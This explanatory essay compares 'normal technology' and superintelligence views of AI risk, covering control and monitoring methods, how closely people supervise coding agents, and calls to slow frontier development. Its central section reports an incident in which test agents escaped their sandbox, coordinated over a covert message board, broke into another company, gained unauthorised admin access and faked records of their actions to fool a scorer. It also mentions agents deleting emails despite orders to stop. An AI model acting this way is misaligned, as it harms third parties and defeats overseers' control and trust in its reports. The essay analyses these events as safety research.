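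Some of the confusion comes from the word "agent", which people use in two ways. Software companies use it for products that take a user's high-level goal, turn it into a plan and act on it, and *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) uses it the same way. People with the superintelligence worldview usually mean a system with goals of its own that it would pursue even against its users' wishes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, is an agent in the software companies' sense, but its popularity doesn't show that it has goals of its own.

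An agent can still do damage without hidden goals. Passi and Singh point out that a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue that goal. If its methods drift from what the user wanted, it may delete files or misallocate resources. Because it works fast across many systems, a small mistake can spread.

### Losing influence without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that doesn't fit either company. It can arise even if the AI isn't plotting anything and its advice is good for the business. The furniture manufacturer closes its factory because machines do the work better and more cheaply, its competitors do the same, and eventually people have little say over the economy.

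They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always been there. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI replaced most human labour, people would lose the income that makes businesses cater to them, and strikes would stop working. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Citizens could try to use politics to protect their economic power, but the companies gaining from the change could spend their profits on political influence.

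People might live well on dividends or state payments, with excellent growth figures, while making fewer and fewer of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction, even if each AI system does what its designers intend.

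Slow diffusion does little to weaken this argument, which assumes that AI will eventually do nearly everything better than people but doesn't assume an intelligence explosion. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stalled while people were still better at some valuable work, they would keep some wages and bargaining power. Narayanan expects people to keep finding such work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to judge when and how to use them, whereas AI may take over the judgement too.

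Narayanan and Kulveit agree that alignment alone won't protect a society that lets AI run its companies. In his keynote, Narayanan treats that future as preventable through policy and politics. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor's plan for keeping people in charge relies mainly on control, which means placing external limits on what a system can do, whatever its goals are. They borrow most of the methods from cybersecurity and the engineering of safe machinery.

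Suppose the furniture manufacturer lets an agent pay its suppliers. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent gets only the access it needs for that job. It can pay approved suppliers up to a fixed amount, but it can't add a supplier or open the personnel files. Monitoring software checks payments as they go out and alerts a person to anything unusual. A fail-safe stops payments if the agent malfunctions, and the company holds each payment for a day so that staff can reverse it. Auditors test the agent before it starts and check its record periodically. All these controls would still apply if the agent wanted to steal.

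A strategic adviser is harder to control in this way. It would need access to the accounts, contracts and staff records, so the company would have to relax least privilege to get useful advice. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about alignment as a defence against misuse. Determining whether a request is harmful requires a great deal of information about the user, and giving a model that information makes the system less secure.

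In the AI Futures Project's reply, Scott Alexander objects by borrowing a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, that a good password will probably protect you unless your adversary is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, in which case nothing will. Alexander argues that ordinary cybersecurity relies on three assumptions that a hostile superintelligence would break: a spam filter is certainly not plotting against its owner, hackers spend limited effort on any one victim, and the legal system outlasts the attack. He thinks the best defence against Mossad is to make sure it never wants to kill you. The CIA presumably has excellent computer security but still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies, and Alexander sees that worry as the equivalent of alignment.

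The joke is a sound objection to any defence that relies on control alone against a powerful adversary. But Mossad is dangerous partly because it has a state's money, staff and weapons. An agent that can only pay approved suppliers has none of these, however clever it is, unless it finds a way round its limits. The objection is therefore strongest for companies that have already handed their decisions to AI, a step Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent. Intelligence agencies vet their officers and still restrict what each one can see, so the comparison supports using both methods.

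In the interview, Cotra also noted that many control schemes use some AI systems to watch others, and that the systems might cooperate against the people relying on them if they were misaligned and collectively very powerful. Narayanan acknowledged that he was assuming defenders could keep up and that there would be clear warning signs if they couldn't. He wants developers to assume that every model can escape and copy itself. Weak models would then cause small problems first, and society could build up defences before strong models arrived.

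The two teams agree on more than this suggests. Alexander calls control an important part of a safety plan, best suited to when AI is close to human ability. In *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to muddle through. He also accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI never became very intelligent or agentic. Narayanan and Kapoor credit alignment with making language models less harmful and less biased. The two teams disagree about whether control will still be enough when AI is far more capable than the people using it.

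### Whether firms that let go lose out

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and has the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think Waymo succeeded partly because of its safety.

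Three companies are a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth case, Tesla, was unresolved when they wrote. Regulators also took away Cruise's licence, so its case doesn't show the effect of the market alone. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that firms in many industries, from steamboats to clothing, neglected safety until regulation made them pay for the harm, because customers couldn't judge how safe a product was. Outsiders would find it even harder to recognise bad advice from an AI strategist than to judge the safety of a steamboat's boiler.

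Narayanan and Kapoor's case against having a person approve every action also shows how competition can weaken oversight. They write that such approval usually makes automation much less useful, so it either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to "a less safe solution". They expect firms to settle on auditing and monitoring. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure to continue until firms have given up substantial control, because AI can work without rest, is cheap to copy and avoids most of the taxes and rules that apply to human labour.

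Which of them is right depends largely on how good the AI is. A firm that gives authority to an AI will do worse in the market if the AI decides badly, but will do better if it makes better decisions than the managers. Narayanan and Kapoor's premise therefore answers worries about incompetent AI well, but it does little to address Agent-4 or gradual disempowerment, where the AI is very good at its job.

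Present-day AI is often not good enough to make a company's decisions on its own. Narayanan said in the keynote that an agent can currently have any two of three properties, but not all three: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings and running without people. He said companies that rushed to automate are now facing the consequences, including legal liability when an agent deletes live data. As long as AI has these limits, competition should favour firms that keep people involved.

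Over time, fewer people may be able to check the AI's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms have less reason to train people for work they expect to automate. Narayanan has noticed a similar pattern in his own research and calls it the "dependence spiral". When he uses AI for a task he hasn't mastered, he loses what little skill he had, so he tries to learn the task first.

### How closely people supervise agents

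The best data on how people supervised AI agents in 2026 comes from programming, and mostly from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in people trusting its agents. The data's main limitation is that, in the words of a headline in The Decoder, "AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else." But programmers are early adopters, and their habits may spread.

Claude Code used to ask for permission before it acted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous ones. According to the software blog Hyrax, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after they had seen 50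 or more requests. An automatic classifier caught 89 per cent. Anthropic then made automatic checking the default on most subscription plans, but large companies on its Enterprise plan still have to choose it.

Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the rubber stamp, and the classifier is the kind of monitoring they recommend. But Kulveit and colleagues could also cite this case as support for their view. Anthropic says that business customers using the automatic mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, though keen users might have completed more anyway. On these figures, a team that insisted on human approval would be slower and less safe. Competition and safety both pushed people out of the routine decisions. That is fine as long as the classifier works, but it missed about 116 of the dangerous commands in the test.

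People keep more control over the larger decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Hyrax reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes, so they seem to read plans much more carefully than individual requests. This looks like a company in the normal-technology view, where people set the goals and machines do the work.

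The study also suggests that directing an agent takes skill. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 15 per cent of sessions met Anthropic's strictest standard of success, compared with 28 to 33 per cent when the user seemed to be at an intermediate level or above. But a model made all these classifications from transcripts. The study also left out non-interactive use, in which no person directs the agent as it works. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity, and people probably supervise it least.

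As people gain experience with AI agents, they approve fewer actions individually but monitor the agents more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with the company's agents. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent, according to a summary posted on a forum run by CFA UK, an investment professionals' body. The experienced users also interrupted it more often. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. But when Claude reviews colleagues' code for him, he reads each review before it goes out.

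According to the same summary, on the most complex tasks Claude stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it. Much of the supervision therefore happens because the agent asks for it. This is useful when the agent aims to do what its user intended, but a company can't rely on it as a control, because an agent with other aims could proceed without asking.

None of this data covers chief executives. People still make 70 per cent of planning decisions. If that share fell steadily and the firms that let it fall did better than the rest, Kulveit and colleagues' account of competition would look right, even if every company still had a person to sign the orders.

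## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and a group of outside investigators have both published long accounts, so people with either worldview can start from much the same facts, but they still disagree about what the harm was and what caused it.

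### What happened

OpenAI was testing how good some of its models were at hacking. The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, played a smaller part.

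Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up. They all had access to an internal service for installing software, and some began storing messages there, using it as a message board. They also reached the internet through flaws in the same service.

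None of this was entirely new in July. The technical report that OpenAI published alongside its summary traces the behaviour back to May.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs left notes for one another, and some reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this late in the month |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the software service | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test could continue |
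| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents put the service out of action | Staff found signs of a break-in, repaired the service and restarted the tests |
| 8–10 July | Agents built a new message board and found login credentials of Hugging Face users on the internet | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
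| 19–20 July | Agents gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own computers | An alert led OpenAI to stop the test and discover its part in the break-in |

OpenAI found out about the break-in largely by accident. The alert on 19 July concerned the attack on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, staff found some Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the break-in. Willison (2026) called this his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

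The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never took part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

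The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, though early accounts assumed that they wanted the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which describes a second check on whether an agent used the intended weakness, and they seem to have wanted to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

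The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI reports that its own customers' data was not affected.

In the following days OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It now requires automated monitoring of the agents' chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works out what to do. The rule covers all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After an alert of the most serious kind, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI also paused some training.

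The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They couldn't run the research model, and they relied on often unreliable AI agents to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the evidence on those questions comes from OpenAI.

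### The argument for catastrophic misalignment

People who fear superintelligence had long expected something like this. Their argument starts from instrumental convergence, Bostrom's idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and stay in operation, even if it doesn't hate anyone or value power for its own sake. Changing a system's goal would make it less likely to achieve the original one, so it also has reason to resist correction, and to hide its resistance if people are looking for signs of it.

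The danger then depends on how capable the system is. When a weak system resists correction, people catch it and fix it. A strong enough system would either succeed in resisting or wait until it could, so its good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence that it accepts correction.

Chatbots seemed to weaken this argument. A language model learns to predict text, which in practice means imitating people, and a model that imitates a kind person has no obvious goal that it would put above other people's interests. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander recalls the answer given in *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote. Companies want agents that finish long tasks, so they train models on tasks and reward success. This teaches the model to pursue success itself. It tries to complete its current task, repeats actions that earned rewards before, and tries to gain abilities that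 would help with tasks in general.

Alexander's example of the middle level is OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which silently opened a calculator and added 1 and 1 in about 5 per cent of unrelated conversations, apparently because training had somehow rewarded using the calculator.

The argument is strongest for goals without a natural end. An agent whose only goal is to pass one test has some reason to seek access, but little reason to keep it afterwards. A general drive to succeed at tasks would be more worrying because it would carry over to the next task.

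### The normal-technology answer

Narayanan and Kapoor answered the paperclip story with their example of a shopping robot whose owners would switch it off after it ran a few red lights. They argue more generally that a system that misreads its instructions badly enough to threaten humanity will also misread them in small jobs. Companies try new systems on small jobs first, and they lose money, customers and sometimes a licence when those systems fail. They then repair the system or abandon it, so a faulty system never gets the authority over factories, weapons or power grids that it would need to cause a catastrophe.

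This assumes that the failures are visible and that an AI system has only as much power as people give it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deceptive alignment, the exception to the first assumption, as a separate problem.

The incident supports the prediction that failures will appear first in small jobs. One of the May cases began when an agent needed online files for a spreadsheet task but had no internet access. It tried to get online through the software service and failed. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note asking whether any other agent had it.

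In March, a commentary in Fortune (2026) described three similar cases from 2026. An agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. Another deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, while she repeatedly told it to stop. A Chinese agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, Anthropic found that its own models had also escaped. Anadolu Agency reported in July that they had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

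The prediction about what people do next was less accurate. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May, June and early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as showing that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Responders knew by 27 June that the agents were using the software service as a message board, but OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the failure a week later did not know about the board or how much it mattered. The company repaired the service and kept testing the same model.

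The assumption about power held up only slightly better. The agents used the permission OpenAI had given them to install software, together with previously unknown flaws, to obtain administrator access that nobody had granted. But that access was limited to computers, lasted only days, and depended on passwords and keys that people could cancel.

### An early loss of control

Alexander calls the incident a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at a task in a way its creators didn't intend. He first lists the mitigating factors: a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, OpenAI had removed some guardrails, and it may have set up the environment badly. He grants that in a sense the agents only did what OpenAI had told them to, but points out that the same is true of the paperclip maximiser.

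Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that breaking into another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways for the agents to finish their task. In many of their chains of thought, the agents described the attack as unethical or outside their task, which supports his view. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and carried on.

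On this reading, the agents' dispositions matter much more than the damage to Hugging Face. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering credentials and access that might be useful to the group. Some ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this was likely to make them fail their own test. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined contained at least one faked action, in which the agent had run a different command from the one recorded.

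The faked records come closest to the concealment that the misalignment argument predicts, but don't quite match it. In every instance Wijk and colleagues saw, the agent's stated purpose was to fool the automatic scorer, not the people running the test. The fakes they noticed were small trials, and the agents didn't try to disguise their reasoning. But people would have read the same records, and a method that fools a scorer could fool an auditor. Alexander also cites an earlier case at Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos had come across the answers to a test, and a tool for reading the model's internal activity showed it planning how to hide this.

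The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls the incident the clearest warning shot so far. OpenAI uses the same phrase about itself.

### A security failure with known remedies

Other writers see the break-in as a badly secured test. Vivek Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, considers it a systems problem more than an alignment problem. He wants accounts of it to read like an air-crash report, and he objects to descriptions of agents as "giddy with excitement" or as sacrificing themselves. His objection is partly about style, but saying that an agent sacrificed itself does suggest a lasting loyalty, whereas the transcripts show only that it wrote certain messages and then ran a command that ended its own run.

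On this reading, the harm is the intrusion itself, and most of the causes are familiar. Many workloads used the same login for the software service. That service could reach the internet, although the sandboxes could not. OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitors on much of its other work but not on these tests. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Scientific American that monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions should be standard, and he was surprised that OpenAI had only now added it.

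OpenAI's later experiments support this reading. When it gave the model the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

Both results are encouraging but need some discounting. OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from the incident, so they were designed to detect behaviour it had already seen. Alerts also help only if staff act on them, and staff had dismissed a correct one on 27 June. The hundredfold reduction would still leave seven agents out of 700, and in the incident a single agent found the working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for all the others to use.

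*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, an August 2026 commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, borrows a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow meant that in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, small faults will sooner or later combine in ways nobody planned for. He thought some technologies of this kind were too dangerous to keep, so the term is less reassuring than it sounds. Someone can call the incident a normal accident without believing that better engineering will prevent the next one.

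Lawfare published a more sceptical argument, that OpenAI had presented a failure as proof of how capable its models are, so that "the apology doubles as an advertisement". Platformer rejected the stronger claim, popular online, that the whole incident was a marketing pitch, pointing out that law enforcement got involved and that OpenAI took days to notice what had happened. Both can be right, since a company may describe a real failure in the most flattering way available.

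In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) thinks that AI attacks are the new normal and that restricting capable models leaves defenders worse off. When Hugging Face wanted help investigating the break-in, leading American models refused because the request looked like hacking, so it used GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model. The case illustrates the dispute between resilience and nonproliferation. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander replies that GLM-5.2 only analysed the records afterwards and did not identify the attacker, and that Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models.

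The two readings conflict less about the cause than they appear to, because the break-in required both agents disposed to cheat and weak security. Agents with no tendency to cheat would not have exploited the flaws, and a sealed sandbox would have kept even cheating agents from reaching Hugging Face. Some agents found the message board and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The readings disagree mainly about which of the two problems people can rely on fixing as models improve. Better sandboxes have to withstand each new model's ability to find flaws, while better training has to produce honest behaviour that developers can't fully verify.

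### Where the main figures stand

Alexander has written more about the break-in than anyone else on the *AI 2027* team. Judging by his published views, Kokotajlo would probably see it as an early and clumsy stage of what his scenario describes. In the scenario, Agent-4 keeps its record clean until OpenBrain trusts it, whereas OpenAI's agents had already drawn attention to themselves in early July by using the software service so heavily that it stopped working.

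Alexander reports that whenever somebody asks Yudkowsky about an event like this, he says roughly that he has imagined this course of events so often that none of it can affect him. OpenAI's repairs probably wouldn't reassure him either, since he and Soares argue in their book that training away the misbehaviour people happen to notice doesn't give a system the goals its developers want.

The following account of Narayanan and Kapoor's view is also inference. Their essay recommends least privilege, monitoring and fail-safes, and OpenAI neglected the first two in this test. They would probably conclude that ordinary precautions would have prevented the break-in, and OpenAI's later experiments give that conclusion some support. OpenAI's behaviour is harder for them to explain. Narayanan wants developers to assume that every model can escape and copy itself. OpenAI did not assume this, even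 though it had more expertise and more warning than almost any other organisation could expect. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that humans will stay in control depends partly on companies taking such advice.

Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, worries about AI takeover but cautioned others who share that worry against claiming too much. In a post that Alexander reproduces, he argues that the incident doesn't show that current alignment training fails, because he suspects OpenAI hadn't given some of the models involved any such training. He isn't sure the training would have prevented the incident.

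### What the event tests

The July incident is good evidence that agents can exceed their authorised scope without anyone telling them to. It is weak evidence of how often a customer's agent will do something similar, because the conditions were extreme. OpenAI had trained the main model for persistence, given it impossible tasks, let it reason at enormous length and removed safeguards. The conditions are still realistic, because companies want persistent agents and will sometimes give them impossible tasks by mistake.

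Containment also failed at several points. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, but the alert that led OpenAI to act came eleven days later. Repairs did not last. The agents that built the second message board came from a model that had trained while the first was in use, so it may have learned the habit there. On 19 July a different unreleased model got into OpenAI's systems with the help of keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, so shutting down one group of agents had not been enough to keep others out.

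The event reveals much less about superhuman ability. The agents did impressive work in finding several previously unknown flaws and combining them quickly, but they also got in one another's way and spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist. They worked faster and in greater numbers than human hackers could, but nothing in the reports suggests that any step was beyond skilled people.

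The break-in is least informative about lasting loss of control. Alexander cites a distinction by Samuel Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, between an AI that misbehaves and one that has escaped its servers and is working to evade human control. The July agents only misbehaved. The foundation's *On the Loose* (2026) says the agents had "gone rogue" but notes that they never copied themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI could therefore stop them by ending their runs. A large share of the agents had already stopped early on 12 July, when many runs ended simultaneously for reasons the investigators could not establish.

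The economist Tyler Cowen apparently took some comfort from how little damage the agents did. Alexander compares this to a patient who learns he has cancer and relaxes because the first symptom is a mild cough. The comparison assumes that the problem will get worse, which is the point in dispute. Still, the damage was small partly because the agents were looking for details of a scoring system. The access they obtained would have allowed far worse damage.

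The claim that a capable system will resist correction remains untested. The agents sought resources and made some attempts to falsify records, but the reports describe no case in which they resisted a person who told them to stop. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI also excluded whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. OpenAI already has a test that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. A version in which the agents learn halfway through that staff are about to end the run would directly test the claim about resisting correction.

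## The calls to slow frontier AI development

Two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited it as one of his two reasons for wanting AI companies to slow down. Other people had already asked for much more. Those who expect superintelligence tend to see such proposals as the minimum that prudence requires. On the normal-technology view, some of these proposals would concentrate power and weaken society's defences to prevent a danger that may not exist.

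### What each proposal asks for

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, goes furthest. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement does not specify who would enforce the ban, though in practice only governments could, or how to determine when a project has come too close to superintelligence.

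An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared at the end of July 2026. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun places it near the start of that summer's surge of public alarm about AI.

In September, Amodei adopted the phrase. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps, each for different people:

1. Every frontier AI company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Banks sometimes have supervisors embedded among their staff in the same way.
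2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei doesn't want companies to stop training models. His other reason for slowing down is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. He fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm like the one in July but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He compares studying the models of that period to prevent deception to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers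 can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. American states could set stricter rules in most areas, and companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks it can be built safely.

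### What had come of them by December 2026

No government appears to have adopted the ban on superintelligence. Amodei's competitors responded more favorably to his first essay. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* criticized the companies because none had named a model it would delay.

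Governments were less welcoming. Vice President Vance thought companies asking for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". According to Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". The Chinese complaint has some basis, since Amodei also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Even so, the US and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

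Also in September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

Anthropic has done the most to put dates on its promises. Punto Informatico's Italian news report *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* describes three measures. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access to new Claude models since mid-October. After training a new model, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using its results to make future models more capable. It has postponed the main training of its next model by six weeks, to January 2027, to work on security.

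Six weeks is only about a third of one doubling if the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, as Anthropic says it does. The 14-day wait hardly matters if AI remains a normal technology and each new generation takes months to build. But if AI could design its successor overnight, the wait would limit a company to about 26 generations a year. The rule would therefore begin to matter just when *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate sharply. This assumes that the company doesn't avoid the rule by calling a new model an update to an old one.

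Meanwhile, companies have continued to release new models. Actualno's Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it listed its shares on the stock market. In response to the calls for a slowdown, Anthropic and OpenAI say they plan to moderate the pace of development without stopping it.

Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and may pass a bill, but Trump could veto it.

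### Why the other side of the fence wants more

The *AI 2027* team regards Amodei's plan as a start. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so slowing down at home would not be enough. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

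In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts companies can build AI safely but doesn't explain why he believes it. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise, but Mowshowitz sees no reason to be sure it would find out in time.

Both critics assume that competition makes voluntary restraint unreliable, and there is evidence for this. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, recalls that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security around Astra. Outside testers then told the company they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company's 2025 safety framework also allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

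### Resilience and nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor do not seem to have replied directly to the autumn proposals, but their position is fairly clear from earlier work, especially the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which they wrote in May 2026. The essay responds to Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of the economy but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary regulation, including bans on selling some products.

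A government might enforce nonproliferation by licensing developers, banning the release of open models that anyone can download, or restricting chip exports. Resilience starts from the assumption that some attackers will get powerful AI anyway. A terrorist with a recipe for a pathogen still has to obtain materials and equipment, so laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders. A criminal can use AI to write a persuasive email, but filters can still block it before it reaches the victim. These defences work whether or not the attacker used AI.

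Narayanan and Kapoor object to nonproliferation mainly because they think it won't last. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and limiting their spread has still taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because the core techniques are widely known and rivals match the best models within months. To keep the restrictions working, governments would have to tighten them repeatedly, until they were deciding what researchers may publish. If the restrictions then failed, a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

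Restriction would also leave everyone dependent on a few models, and worms exploited a similar dependence on Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Defenders would also lose useful tools. Programs that automatically find security flaws have been "superhuman" for years compared with an unaided person. Although anyone could download them, they became a core part of defence. American governments had earlier tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, but they eventually gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

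Resilience is hard to put into practice, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. It requires schools, hospitals, power companies and many public agencies to act, with money and coordination that governments aren't good at providing. Restricting a handful of companies is much easier, which is partly why it appeals to politicians. Defenders also may not keep up, even when harmless tools arrive first. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that early internet worms upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

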